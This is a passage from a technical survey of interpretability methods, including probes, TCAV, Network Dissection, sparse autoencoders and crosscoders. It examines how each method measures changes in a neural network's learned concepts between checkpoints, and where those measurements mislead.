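The two probes are about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the second could have reached nearly the same accuracy by memorising. Using selectivity instead of accuracy can even reverse a comparison. From ELMo's first layer to its second, the linear probe's accuracy fell from 97.2 to 96.6 percent, while its selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4. If these had been two checkpoints, we would have measured a slight loss by accuracy but a gain by selectivity.

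*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that a probe's success on the random tags of a control task comes from the probe alone. If it did, the probe should do equally well on any representation. Hewitt and Liang's own figures support this objection, since they imply that the linear probe's accuracy on random tags was 71.2 percent in the first layer and 65.2 percent in the second. The first layer apparently makes individual words easier to identify, so the score on random tags partly reflects what the network represents. Control tasks are still useful for warning of memorisation, but subtracting their scores doesn't leave a pure measure of the network's knowledge.

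The danger is greater for vision probes fitted to few images. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained each probe on 100 images in a space with far more than 100 dimensions, and all 148 probes separated their training images perfectly. Success on the training images is therefore no evidence about the concept. Held-out accuracy is better evidence, but it can come largely from the surroundings, as they showed with probes trained without a single horse.

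*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) warns that the gap between a frozen probe's score and a refitted probe's score doesn't separate rotation from information loss. For a language model trained with a coding reward, the score of a probe frozen on the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell from 0.864 to 0.792. The refitted probe's drop of 0.072 is not necessarily the true loss, nor is the other 0.078 necessarily movement. A refitted probe can pick up cues that training has strengthened, and these may hide a loss of what the original probe was reading.

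Post-training can leave information nearly intact at some positions in the input and weaken it at others, so a probe's score also depends on where a researcher fits it. *Represented but misread* (2026) moved probes for a text's authorship from base language models to their post-trained versions. It measured them in d′, the distance between two groups' average scores in standard deviations. At the positions of the text, the average deficit was at most 0.15 at every depth. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, even refitted probes did worse after post-training in four of six model families, by as much as 0.90 for Gemma 3 4B.

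Jiang and colleagues' own measure also has this problem. An ImageNet network's outputs don't match the classes of a new task, such as distinguishing 200 bird species. They therefore froze the network, trained a new linear classifier on its second-to-last layer, and used the classifier's scores to define what the pre-trained network knew about the new task. Their figure for the pre-trained network thus depends on how well that classifier learned.

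### Changes in strength

Network Dissection recomputes each unit's activation threshold T_k at every checkpoint, so that the unit exceeds it at 0.5 percent of positions. Suppose fine-tuning halves every activation of a dog unit. The threshold halves too, so the mask covers the same pixels and the unit's IoU with every concept stays the same. But if the next layer gives the unit a weight of 2 in the score for "dog", an activation of 3 that falls to 1.5 now adds 3 to that score instead of 6. If a photograph of a dog used to score 6 for "dog" and 5 for another class, it now scores 3 for "dog" and still 5 for the other class, so the network mislabels it.

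Recomputing the threshold makes sense because a unit's scale is arbitrary as long as the next layer can compensate, which is part of why Zhou and colleagues call the IoU "comparable across networks". If the next layer's weight on the unit had doubled from 2 to 4 as the activation fell from 3 to 1.5, the score would still be 6 and nothing would be lost. But with the threshold fixed at 2, the unit's mask would be empty, wrongly suggesting a loss. Because a recomputed threshold can also hide a real weakening, a researcher has to look at the activation together with the next layer's weights to distinguish a weakening from a harmless change of scale.

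A feature's strength also affects how much other features interfere with it. In Masip and colleagues' account, halving the length of a feature's vector leaves its capacity unchanged if the vector is perpendicular to all the others, and realigning the readout can then restore the lost performance. If the vector overlaps with another, its capacity falls. For example, halving the length of the "dog" vector at (0.8, 0.6) reduces its capacity beside "grass" from 0.74 to 0.41. The IoU of a unit that tracks this feature may not reflect the change.

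TCAV has a similar limitation because it counts only the signs of derivatives. If fine-tuning makes a class a hundred times less sensitive to "striped" but leaves every derivative positive, the TCAV score stays at 1. If the network stops using the concept, every derivative is zero and the score is 0, the same as for a concept that counts against the class in every image. Refitting the concept vector at the same checkpoint can also flip the signs of derivatives near zero. If 60 of 100 zebra photographs have clearly positive derivatives and the other 40 flip together, the score can be 1.0 on one fit and 0.6 on the next.

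*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces each yes-or-no vote with Φ(αS), where S is the derivative, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α is a constant that sets how sharply the vote changes near zero. With α = 1, a derivative of 0.1 counts as 0.54 and one of −0.1 as 0.46, so a change of sign near zero barely alters the vote. A drop in the derivative from 2 to 1 lowers the vote from 0.98 to 0.84, whereas ordinary TCAV would count both as a yes.

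This fixes much of the instability, but the score still doesn't measure an amount of knowledge. With one of the two settings that Schnoor and colleagues recommend for α, the score is a calibrated probability that the concept has a positive influence. It could therefore rise even as a network became less sensitive to stripes, if researchers became more certain that the influence was positive, for example by collecting more pictures.

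### Knowledge outside the probe dataset

These scores can only show changes in the concepts that researchers test. If a network knows 200 concepts and the test covers 100 of them, fine-tuning could destroy 50 of the others and leave measured retention at 100 percent.

Ramaswamy and colleagues showed how much the probe dataset affects explanations of the same network. They explained one scene classifier using images from ADE20k and then images from Pascal, two of the collections that make up Broden. For "hockey arena", the most important concepts were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with ADE20k, and "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. For "corn field", ADE20k gave "field", "plant", "sky" and "streetlight", while Pascal's list began with "tire", "sky" and "dog". Dogs appear in 12 percent of Pascal's images but only 0.5 percent of ADE20k's.

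Ramaswamy and colleagues found that about half of the units changed labels between datasets. Most of these units didn't clearly detect both concepts, since their IoU for the other dataset's label was usually below 0.04. So most of the changes don't seem to come from units that clearly respond to two concepts, such as pool tables and horses, and get whichever label scores higher on each dataset.

The concept vectors also differed between datasets. For 32 concepts that probes could read well from both datasets, the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine of less than 0.1. Part of this is refitting noise, but the cosines were lower than those Schmalwasser and colleagues found when they redrew only the random images. The networks and fitting methods weren't identical, though.

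The same thing happens with text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most activated individual units of the language model BERT. Among questions from Quora, unit 221 of the last layer responded to those about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, it responded to those about historical events, or perhaps to those that begin with a date. Among sentences from novels, it seemed to respond to something else. Across four datasets, the units they examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

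Two annotators both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets of top sentences for units, compared with 14 percent of random sets, so they weren't just imagining these patterns. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect partly to the datasets occupying such different regions of BERT's activation space that a linear classifier can tell them apart. A direction can have a consistent meaning within one region and a different meaning elsewhere.

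Even if researchers use the same probe dataset at both checkpoints, as Zhou and colleagues did, the change they measure can depend on which dataset they chose. Suppose fine-tuning changes how unit 221 responds to questions about songs but not how it responds to dated events. A researcher using the Quora questions would find that the unit had changed, while one using the Wikipedia sentences would find that it hadn't.

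Broden's concepts are not a random sample of what a network knows, so the share of them it keeps is not a reliable estimate of the share of its knowledge it keeps. A random sample of 100 concepts could give a decent estimate, but no one has a full inventory of the network's knowledge to draw from. Broden instead contains what the makers of earlier datasets chose to label. Such lists can also include things the network hardly knows. When Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on an ImageNet network's features, Broden's concepts were generally harder to learn than the scene classes they are used to explain. For instance, "toilet" and "shower" were harder to learn than "bathroom".

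An algorithm that finds concepts itself does not need a fixed list, but what it finds still depends on the data it is run on. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that any subset of the training data may omit concepts that a model uses, and that running such methods on all of a large language model's pre-training data would take too much computation. It recommends developing methods that start with a small dataset and extend it towards inputs likely to contain new concepts. This could reduce the number of missed concepts, but when a search stops finding new ones, the network may still use others that the search cannot find.

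### No common unit, and double counting

Almost any score can satisfy the two sums that an exact measure requires. Jiang and colleagues count the smaller of an item's two strengths as preserved (provided that it pushes the output in the same direction at both checkpoints) and whatever is left over as discarded or new. Nothing prevents someone from doing the same with the IoU:

| Concept | IoU before | IoU after | Preserved | Discarded | New |
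| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Grass | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Total | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Both sums are correct (0.11 + 0.02 = 0.13 and 0.11 + 0.04 = 0.15), but 0.13 isn't an amount of anything. IoU is a ratio of areas, and its highest possible value depends on how much of the dataset a concept covers, so a loss of 0.02 on "dog" and the same loss on "grass" needn't be equally serious. Probe accuracy is a share of test examples, a TCAV score is a share of a class's images, and these measures can't be converted into one another. The length of a probe's vector doesn't measure an amount of knowledge either. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues explain that when a logistic probe separates its training examples perfectly and has no penalty on large weights, the ideal length is infinite, so only the direction is meaningful.

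One could convert probe results into bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. This would at least correct for the fact that a percentage point of accuracy represents more information at some accuracy levels than at others. In a balanced test with equal error rates for both answers, raising accuracy from 50 to 60 percent adds only 0.03 bits, while raising it from 90 to 100 percent adds 0.47.

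Scores for overlapping concepts can't be added, even when they are measured in bits. Suppose a quarter of the images show a dog, a quarter show a cat and half show no animal, and that probes detect "dog", "cat" and "animal" perfectly. Their scores are 0.81, 0.81 and 1 bit, which add up to 2.62 bits, but knowing which of the three kinds an image belongs to gives only 1.5 bits. Suppose fine-tuning then destroys the difference between dogs and cats but leaves "animal" intact. The network loses 0.5 bits, but the total of the scores falls by 1 bit, to 1.62, because the lost distinction is counted under both "dog" and "cat".

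The correct total comes from measuring the concepts jointly. This is easy for three concepts, but Broden has 1,197, and their possible combinations far outnumber the images in any dataset. A joint measure therefore requires strong assumptions about which concepts depend on which.

Nicolson and colleagues produced this kind of overlap on purpose, with artificial images of coloured shapes. In one version of the dataset, only triangles could be red. A network trained on this version had to recognise striped triangles. For that class, TCAV gave high scores to "striped", "triangle" and "red", although colour was not part of its definition. The network made no errors on the 2,374 test images with striped triangles. Nicolson and colleagues infer that the network probably didn't use "red", and that "red" scored high because its vector had become similar to the vector for "triangle".

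That inference isn't certain, because a red shape in this dataset is always a triangle, so a network could use the colour as additional evidence and still make no mistakes. Either way, adding the scores for "red" and "triangle" would count some of the same evidence twice. The overlap can also be negative. The vector for "red" partly meant "not blue" and "not green", since each shape had only one colour.

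Scores also can't safely be added across layers. In the same study, the TCAV score for "cross" suggested a positive influence on a class in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although probes could identify shapes from every layer with over 93 percent accuracy. For 23 percent of the concept and class pairs in the artificial dataset, and 14 percent of those tested on an ImageNet classifier, the scores in at least a quarter of the layers indicated the opposite direction of influence from the rest.

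Concept amounts can add up to something meaningful if they are required to sum to the network's output. If the last layer computes a weighted sum of activations, and a dictionary reconstructs those activations as a sum of concepts, each concept's contribution to the class score follows directly. But different dictionaries divide the same score differently. For example, suppose the crop of a dog on grass has activations (2, 2, 2) for fur, fine texture and green. If the class score is fur minus half of green, it equals 2 − 1 = 1.

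| Dictionary | Contributions to the score | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Dog" (2, 1, 0) and "grass" (0, 1, 2) | Dog 2, grass −1 | 1 |
| "Dog" (2, 1, 0) and "dog on grass" (2, 2, 2) | Dog 0, dog on grass 1 | 1 |

Both sums equal the output, yet "dog" contributes 2 in one dictionary and nothing in the other. If an analyst used the first dictionary before fine-tuning and the second afterwards, the network would seem to have stopped using "dog" on this crop, even if no weight had changed. This could easily happen, since dictionaries also vary between training runs. Jiang and colleagues avoid this particular ambiguity by using groups of image patches or words as their items, which are the same for every network that sees the same input.

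### How far "could not quantify" holds

The claim that concept-based methods could not quantify changes in knowledge is too strong if taken literally, since a count of kept labels or a drop in probe accuracy is a quantity. The claim holds if "exact changes" means amounts that share one unit, don't overlap, and don't depend on the choice of coordinates. The obstacle is that somebody has to decide what counts as one item and how to measure its amount, not that concepts can't be measured. Jiang and colleagues also made such a decision when they chose the log-odds of the correct class as their unit.

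| Number | Question it answers |
| --- | --- |
| Units that kept their label | How many units still match the same listed concept best? |
| IoU of one unit | How well do its strongest activations outline the concept, whatever their strength? |
| Accuracy of a frozen probe | Does the old readout still work on these examples? |
| Accuracy of a refitted probe | How well can a new readout of this kind tell these examples apart? |
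| TCAV score | For what share of a class's images does a small step along this direction raise the class score? |

Any of these can be the right question. An engineer who wants to keep using an old probe to flag unsafe prompts after fine-tuning needs to know the frozen probe's accuracy. If it has dropped, it doesn't matter for this purpose whether the concept's representation moved or was lost.

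## Comparing two checkpoints in one learned dictionary

A frozen probe tracks one concept. To track hundreds of concepts through fine-tuning, researchers need a set of features that mean the same thing at both checkpoints, which a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can supply. They can apply the earlier checkpoint's SAE to the later checkpoint, train an SAE on each checkpoint and match the latents, or train one dictionary on both checkpoints together.

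The choice of dictionary matters even if fine-tuning only rotates a layer's activation space and the later layers compensate. The old SAE's directions would then be wrong, so many of its latents would seem to disappear. Two separately trained SAEs could still have matching latents that activate on the same images. A joint dictionary could store both the old and new directions of each concept.

### Keeping the earlier dictionary

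Filus and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on image classes in stages. In the simplest case, it learned five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and then the other five. They did the same with two groups of 20 classes from Tiny ImageNet, and with a sequence of ten such groups. After each stage, they trained an SAE on the network's features for the classes it had just learned. After training the network further, they passed images of those classes through it and applied the old SAE to the new features.

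To allow for drift, they also fitted a linear translation from the new features back to the old ones. It uses the matrix W and vector b that minimise the average of

‖W h_new(x) + b − h_old(x)‖²

over the old task's training images. They then applied the old SAE to the translated features of test images.

A latent counts as active if it exceeds its average activation on at least 5 percent of the old task's images. Latents that were active at the earlier checkpoint can have these outcomes:

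| Outcome | Condition at the later checkpoint |
| --- | --- |
| Retained | Active on the new features without translation |
| Seemingly deleted | Not active without translation |
| Recovered | Seemingly deleted, but active after translation |
| Decodable | Not recovered, but a newly trained classifier predicts it from the new features with an F1 score above 0 |
| Lost | Not recovered, and the classifier's F1 score is 0 |

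The last three outcomes divide the latents that seem to have been deleted into three groups. The classifier's F1 score is 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses), so it is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 if there are no hits.

The researchers compared ordinary fine-tuning with three methods designed to limit forgetting. The accuracies below are for the first five CIFAR-10 classes, before and after the network learned the other five.

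| Training method | How it protects the old task | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | It doesn't | 93.3% | 66.9% |
| Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) | Penalises changes to weights that mattered for it | 72.3% | 46.1% |
| Dark Experience Replay (DER++) | Replays stored examples and the network's earlier outputs | 93.4% | 85.6% |
| Learning without Forgetting (LwF) | Keeps the old outputs similar on new images | 91.4% | 90.8% |

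Ordinary fine-tuning and EWC each lost about 26 points and had the largest shares of seemingly deleted latents. Translation reversed much of the apparent deletion, and on the two Tiny ImageNet groups it reduced deletion under LwF almost to zero. Over the sequence of ten groups, more latents seemed deleted with each new group. Translation still recovered many of them, though somewhat fewer as training went on, except under LwF.

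EWC forgot much more than DER++ at the output, but its seemingly deleted latents were easier to predict from the new features. Filus and colleagues conclude that DER++ preserves old knowledge more in the outputs, and EWC and LwF more in the internal organisation. Selection could explain part of the difference in predictability, because DER++ had fewer seemingly deleted latents, and they may have been the hardest ones to keep.

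No latent met the criterion for "lost". Filus and colleagues infer that these networks often forget by losing access to information that is still there. Classifiers trained on the old features also regained most of their accuracy after translation, which is good evidence that some information was hidden instead of erased. The evidence that nothing was lost is much weaker.

### What a successful translation shows

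A translation can restore a latent's activity without restoring the concept. Suppose a latent had an activation of 1 on images with dogs and 0 on others, and the new features encode grass but not dogs. Half of the images show grass. A dog appears in 60 percent of those and in 10 percent of the rest. The best linear prediction of the dog latent from grass is

0.1 + 0.5 × grass,

which gives 0.6 on images with grass and 0.1 on images without. The latent's old average was 0.35, so after translation it exceeds this average on half of the images and counts as recovered. But the network can't distinguish a dog on a lawn from an empty lawn.

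The definition of "retained" has a similar gap, because it depends on how often a latent is active, not on which images activate it. A latent that responded to 6 percent of the images before fine-tuning and a completely different 6 percent afterwards would count as retained. The researchers inspected the top images for selected latents and found similar motifs at both checkpoints, including brown furry objects and penguins. One recovered latent had responded to green plants, water and bison on grass, and its top images after fine-tuning also included a girl in a sombrero. Correlating every latent's activations before and after fine-tuning would test more thoroughly whether latents still respond to the same images.

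An accurate translation shows that the old features can be read linearly from the new ones. It does not show that the later network uses them, or that they survived from the first task, since training on the second task could have produced similar features. As in the unlearning experiment with airplanes, testing whether they survived requires a baseline. Filus and colleagues do not include one, which here would be the same translation fitted to a network that had never learned the old classes.

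The criterion F1 = 0 is almost impossible to meet. Suppose a latent is active on 50 of 1,000 test images, and a classifier guesses by coin toss for each image. On average it gets 25 hits, 475 false alarms and 25 misses, for an F1 score of 50/550, or about 0.09. To score 0, it would have to miss all 50, and the chance of that is about one in 10¹⁵. A classifier that never predicted the latent would also score 0, but the researchers gave the rare positive examples extra weight, which discourages this.

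Filus and colleagues acknowledge that a very low F1 score may mean a concept is barely recoverable. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on active and inactive images, is easier to interpret because guessing gives 0.5. One decodable latent, whose top images included cats and cars, had an F1 of 0.28 and a balanced accuracy of 0.75. A researcher could count a concept as lost when its classifier scores no better than one trained on shuffled labels.

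The dictionary also leaves out part of the old features. The SAEs explained more than 60 percent of the variance, so they may have missed nearly 40 percent. If fine-tuning destroyed a concept in that remainder, the loss would not appear in any of the five outcomes. To check that the active latents contained what mattered, the researchers removed the other latents' contributions and found that classifiers lost little accuracy. But classifiers on the raw features could still use the unexplained remainder, so some of their accuracy may have come from there. Classifiers that used only the latents also did well, which is better evidence, though telling 5 or 20 classes apart may require much less information than the layer contains.

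The researchers also tried a three-layer translation, which could have undone more complicated changes than the one-layer version. It recovered at most a few extra latents and usually did slightly worse, so most of the reversible drift seems to have been linear.

### A dictionary of words for CLIP

A fixed dictionary can also consist of ordinary words. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) uses one to examine prompt learning in CLIP. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its vector with the vectors of captions such as "a photo of a dog". Prompt learning replaces the words "a photo of a" with vectors tuned on labelled images, here 16 per class. The tuned vectors usually don't correspond to a readable sentence.

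Kamiya and colleagues described each caption vector z as a weighted sum of the vectors for 10,000 common words. If these are the columns of C, the weights w minimise

½‖Cw − z‖² + λ(w₁ + w₂ + …), with no negative weights.

They first subtracted the average word vector, because CLIP's text vectors share a large common component, then rescaled the results to length 1. The same words describe the caption before and after prompt learning, so their ranks are directly comparable.

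On average across 11 datasets, 1.6 of the ten highest-ranked words stayed in the top ten and 6.8 fell below rank 100. On EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images, an average of 0.3 words stayed in the top ten, and accuracy rose by 60.3 percentage points. In its class "Annual Crop Land", "farmland" and "crops" dropped out of the top ten, while "defend" and "baseman" entered it. Datasets with larger changes in their word weights tended to have larger gains in accuracy (a correlation of 0.64), but there are only 11 datasets and EuroSAT is an extreme case.

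This turnover came from a change in the input to the text network, though it could easily be mistaken for forgetting. CLIP's weights were frozen throughout, and restoring the words "a photo of a" restores the original caption vectors exactly.

The word "baseman" does not necessarily mean that the new prompt has anything to do with baseball, either. The top ten words are a small part of the decomposition, which needed about 450 words to reconstruct a learned caption vector with a cosine similarity of 0.98. Words with similar vectors can also replace each other with little effect on the fit. Kamiya and colleagues therefore attribute the turnover to some mixture of prompt learning and instability in the decomposition. Relearning the prompt from another random seed would help separate the two.

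Hyesu Lim and colleagues' PatchSAE method uses SAE latents to compare CLIP's image features before and after a type of prompt learning that adapts both images and text. Their paper describes the change as a selective remapping of visual concepts. According to Kamiya and colleagues, the paper found that adaptation adjusts existing visual features instead of creating entirely new ones. Lim and colleagues also masked the most active latents to test their influence, an intervention the word study did not include.

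A dictionary trained only on an earlier network has no entry for a concept that first appears later, so it can track old concepts but is a poor tool for finding new ones.

### Matching separately trained dictionaries

Training another SAE at the later checkpoint can reveal new concepts, but it requires matching the new latents to those of the earlier SAE. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*. They trained a small 12-layer vision transformer on ImageNet for 300 epochs. At many combinations of epoch and layer, they trained an SAE with 960 latents on the CLS vector, which collects information about the whole image.

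For each latent, they calculated two scores at every other combination of epoch and layer. The first applies the latent's own SAE there and uses Spearman's correlation to measure whether it ranks the images in the same order. The second is the latent's highest correlation with any latent of the SAE trained there. The final score is the larger of the two:

r = max(correlation using the old SAE, best correlation with a new latent).

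Taking the larger score protects against a failure in either SAE. The old SAE can fail because a concept has changed direction, and the new one because it hasn't learned a latent for the concept.

During training, many latents became most detectable in shallower layers than before. The average shift was about 2.5 layers in the regions with the strongest movement, and most of it happened early in training. At most 4 percent of the latents from any starting point moved to deeper layers. Latents in deep layers settled sooner than those in shallow ones.

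The latents also became more specific to single classes. Järve and colleagues called a latent class-specific if its normalised activation for its second-strongest class was less than half that for its strongest.

| Epoch | Active latents examined | Class-specific | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 825 | 70 | 8% |
| 100 | 959 | 259 | 27% |
| 200 | 1,308 | 401 | 31% |
| 300 | 1,406 | 461 | 33% |

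The number rose from 70 to 461 partly because more latents were active, but the share also roughly quadrupled, mostly in the first 100 epochs. This is good evidence that the representation became more organised around classes. The number doesn't show how many classes the network had learned, because an SAE with 960 latents can't have a separate latent for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The researchers suggest that this limit explains why many deep latents responded to several classes. A larger dictionary might have produced a different count from the same network.

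### The bias of a best match

Picking the best of 960 candidates raises the score even if none of them truly corresponds. If the latents were unrelated, this effect would be small with 50,000 test images. A single correlation would have a standard error of about 0.0045, and the largest of 960 would typically be about 0.014. With the 2,700 test images of the researchers' other dataset, the largest would be about 0.06. But many real latents respond to overlapping groups of classes, so a latent whose concept has vanished may still have a fairly good match.

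Järve and colleagues also count a latent as present wherever its score exceeds half of its best score outside its own epoch and layer. If that best score is 0.2, a correlation of 0.11 is enough. They chose a relative threshold because latents differ in their typical scores, but with this threshold even a poorly matched latent appears to persist somewhere. They report no chance level for the best match. A second SAE trained on the same checkpoint would be a useful baseline, since SAEs can differ between runs on the same network.

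Uneven dictionary quality could also affect apparent movement between layers. The researchers trained every SAE for 150 epochs rather than until it stopped improving, and reconstruction was worse in deeper layers and later in training. If the SAEs there missed more concepts, good matches in deep layers would become rarer over time, and latents would seem to move towards earlier layers. The score from the old SAE reduces this risk but may not remove it.

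Another problem with best matches is that several old latents can match the same new one. Suppose that in a set of 1,000 images, one latent responds to 50 images of huskies and another to 50 of wolves. After fine-tuning, a single latent responds equally to all 100. Its correlation with each old latent is 0.69, so both seem to have survived, although the distinction between them may be gone.

Splitting a concept can lower the best match even when no information is lost. Suppose an old latent equals the sum of "dog ears" and "dog snout", and the new dictionary has a separate latent for each. If the two vary independently and equally, the best match is only 0.71, even though their sum reproduces the old latent exactly. A best match of about 0.7 can therefore mean either that the concept was fully preserved or that a distinction was lost.

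### Predicting one network's concepts from another

Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, avoid the splitting problem. Their method, RSVC, uses CRAFT to find ten concepts per class in each of two networks. It then tries to predict the amount of each concept in the first network from all the activations of the second. If u holds the amounts for one concept and the matrix A the second network's activations, the weights w minimise

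the average of (Aw − u)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …).

The similarity score is the correlation between predicted and actual amounts on new images. In the reported comparison, prediction usually gave higher scores than best matches did, as the example of ears and snouts would suggest.

As a control with a known difference, they also trained two networks on bird photographs with added pink squares. In one training set, the square appeared on 70 percent of the photographs of common eiders, so it helped to identify them. In the other, it appeared on half of all photographs regardless of species. The first network developed a concept for the square. The second network's activations could not predict that concept at all, although they predicted two other eider concepts well. Linear prediction can therefore fail when a concept is missing, at least when training has taught a network to ignore it.

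Another experiment shows why a translation needs a baseline. Kondapaneni and colleagues trained a network without the 169 classes of waterbirds, then retrained only its last layer on all the classes. It reached 25 percent accuracy, compared with 34 percent for a network trained on everything. Yet it had only slightly more dissimilar concepts than a network that differed from the fully trained network only in its random seed. Most of the fully trained network's concepts could therefore be read from a network whose earlier layers had never trained on waterbirds. In a network trained on waterbirds first and other birds afterwards, the same high translation scores might be mistaken for retained knowledge.

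Two networks fine-tuned on birds from the same pre-trained weights, but with different seeds, had an average similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.80 for networks with different kinds of pre-training. So a similarity of 0.89 between two checkpoints might reflect ordinary variation in fine-tuning.

Low similarity matters only if the concept affects the output. One test replaced a concept's amounts in the first network with the amounts predicted from the second, then ran the rest of the first network. Replacing poorly predicted concepts changed the class scores more, but only if the concepts were important to the first network. One ResNet-50 concept, for hands lifting barbells, was both important and hard to predict from a vision transformer. The predicted amounts were too high for pictures of weight plates.

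Kondapaneni and colleagues' method could compare a network before and after fine-tuning, though they did not use it that way. An analyst could look for lost concepts by predicting the old network's concepts from the new network's activations, and for gained concepts by doing the reverse. The number of losses and gains found would depend on how many concepts the analyst requested. When Kondapaneni and colleagues raised the number requested from 10 to 20 per class, the number of dissimilar concepts rose disproportionately.

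### One dictionary for both checkpoints

A crosscoder is a version of the SAE that learns from several networks or layers at once, so there is no need to match latents afterwards. Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced it in 2024. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used it to compare the language model Gemma 2 2B with the version Google fine-tuned for chat.

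For each token x, the crosscoder takes the activations of both models and computes one amount f_j(x) for each latent j. Each latent has two directions, one for each model:

h_base(x) ≈ Σ_j f_j(x) d_j^base + b^base

h_chat(x) ≈ Σ_j f_j(x) d_j^chat + b^chat.

If a concept is important in both models, both of its directions need a substantial length. If it exists only in the chat model, its base direction can shrink to zero. The relative norm expresses this as a number between 0 and 1:

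Δ_j = ½ [1 + (‖d_j^chat‖ − ‖d_j^base‖) / max(‖d_j^chat‖, ‖d_j^base‖)].

Minder and colleagues call latents shared if Δ is between 0.4 and 0.6, chat-only if it is at least 0.9, and base-only if it is at most 0.1.

| Length in base model | Length in chat model | Δ | Category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Shared |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.975 | Chat-only |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.025 | Base-only |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | None |

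This rule handles a pure rotation well. If fine-tuning rotated every d_j to Qd_j, the lengths would stay the same and every latent would remain shared. But the rule would not detect the rotation, so researchers would have to compare the directions themselves. Masip and colleagues study such changes after using transcoders to place features in a common space. Transcoders are related to SAEs, as Filus and colleagues explain.

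The relative norm is sensitive to scale. If fine-tuning doubled all the activations and the next layer halved them, Δ would rise from 0.5 to 0.75 for every latent without any change in the output. Minder and colleagues saw a mild version of this. Activations were generally larger in the chat model, which shifted the whole distribution of Δ towards that model.

### How a penalty can make shared concepts look exclusive

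The original crosscoder keeps few latents active by adding an L1 penalty to the loss, proportional to

Σ_j f_j(x) (‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^chat‖).

Minder and colleagues found that this penalty can produce chat-only latents for concepts that both models have. One cause is shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes 1 to the chat activations and 0.1 to the base activations. For each model, the crosscoder's contribution s minimises (c − s)² + λs, where c is the true contribution. The solution is s = c − λ/2, or 0 if that is negative. With λ = 0.2, s is 0.9 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The latent looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model represents the same concept at a tenth of the strength.

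The penalty also allows what the researchers call latent decoupling. One shared latent with length 1 in both models has a penalty of f × (1 + 1) = 2f. Two separate latents, one chat-only and one base-only, have a total penalty of f + f = 2f, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared version. If the crosscoder learns the separate version, fine-tuning seems to have deleted one concept and added another. The researchers found such pairs, with a chat-only and a base-only latent that had identical directions.

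To detect these errors, they measured how well a supposedly chat-only latent fits each model's activations. For the base model, they find the scale β that minimises

Σ_x ‖β f_j(x) d_j^chat − h_base(x)‖².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

β_base = Σ_x f_j(x) (d_j^chat · h_base(x)) / Σ_x f_j(x)² ‖d_j^chat‖².

They calculate β_chat in the same way and take the ratio ν = β_base/β_chat. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. They can also identify the cause by applying the test separately to the part of the base activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses. Decoupled concepts appear in the reconstructed part, and shrunken concepts appear in the missed part.

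Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents in the crosscoder with the L1 penalty failed this test. To fix this, the researchers replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents. BatchTopK does not penalize long directions, so small contributions can survive. A decoupled pair also takes up two of the limited places, where a shared latent would take up one. Most chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed the test.

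They also tested whether the latents affected behaviour. They added selected latents' contributions to the base model's activations, ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result, and measured how much this narrowed the gap between the resulting predictions and those of the real chat model. For the first nine tokens of a response (excluding the very first), the more chat-specific half of the selected BatchTopK latents, ranked by relative norm, closed 50 percent of the gap, while the other half closed 6 percent. In the L1 crosscoder, the same ranking did not identify the latents that mattered.

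These results show that the BatchTopK crosscoder is a much better tool for finding what chat training changed, but its dictionary still misses a great deal. Over full responses, adding all of its latents closed 59 percent of the gap. Substituting only the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder could not reconstruct closed slightly more.

A chat-only latent need not represent a newly learned concept either. Suppose the earlier network represents dogs along a direction d and doesn't respond to wolves. After fine-tuning, it represents both along d. A crosscoder could describe this with a shared latent for dogs and a chat-only latent for wolves, both pointing along d. The chat-only latent would look like a new feature, even though the network had applied an old one to more inputs. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that crosscoders can't distinguish these cases.

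Many of the chat-only latents had clear meanings. One responded strongly to questions about the model's own feelings, with an activation of 57 for "When were you scared?" compared with 16 for "When are people scared?". Others responded to false statements by the user or to different reasons for refusing a request. About 40 percent of the chat-only latents were active mostly on the special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Their number may therefore depend heavily on how much of the probe text is formatted as a conversation.

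### Crosscoders on pre-training checkpoints

A crosscoder can cover more than two checkpoints. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders on sets of two or three checkpoints from the pre-training of three language models, each with about a billion parameters. They wanted to know which latents help with subject–verb agreement, as in choosing "are" over "is" after "the students".

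They measured a latent's effect at each checkpoint by estimating how much switching it off would reduce the preference for the correct verb. Its relative effect at checkpoint c is

|E_c| / (|E₁| + |E₂| + |E₃|),

where E_c is its effect at that checkpoint. These are some results for Pythia, at checkpoints after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training:

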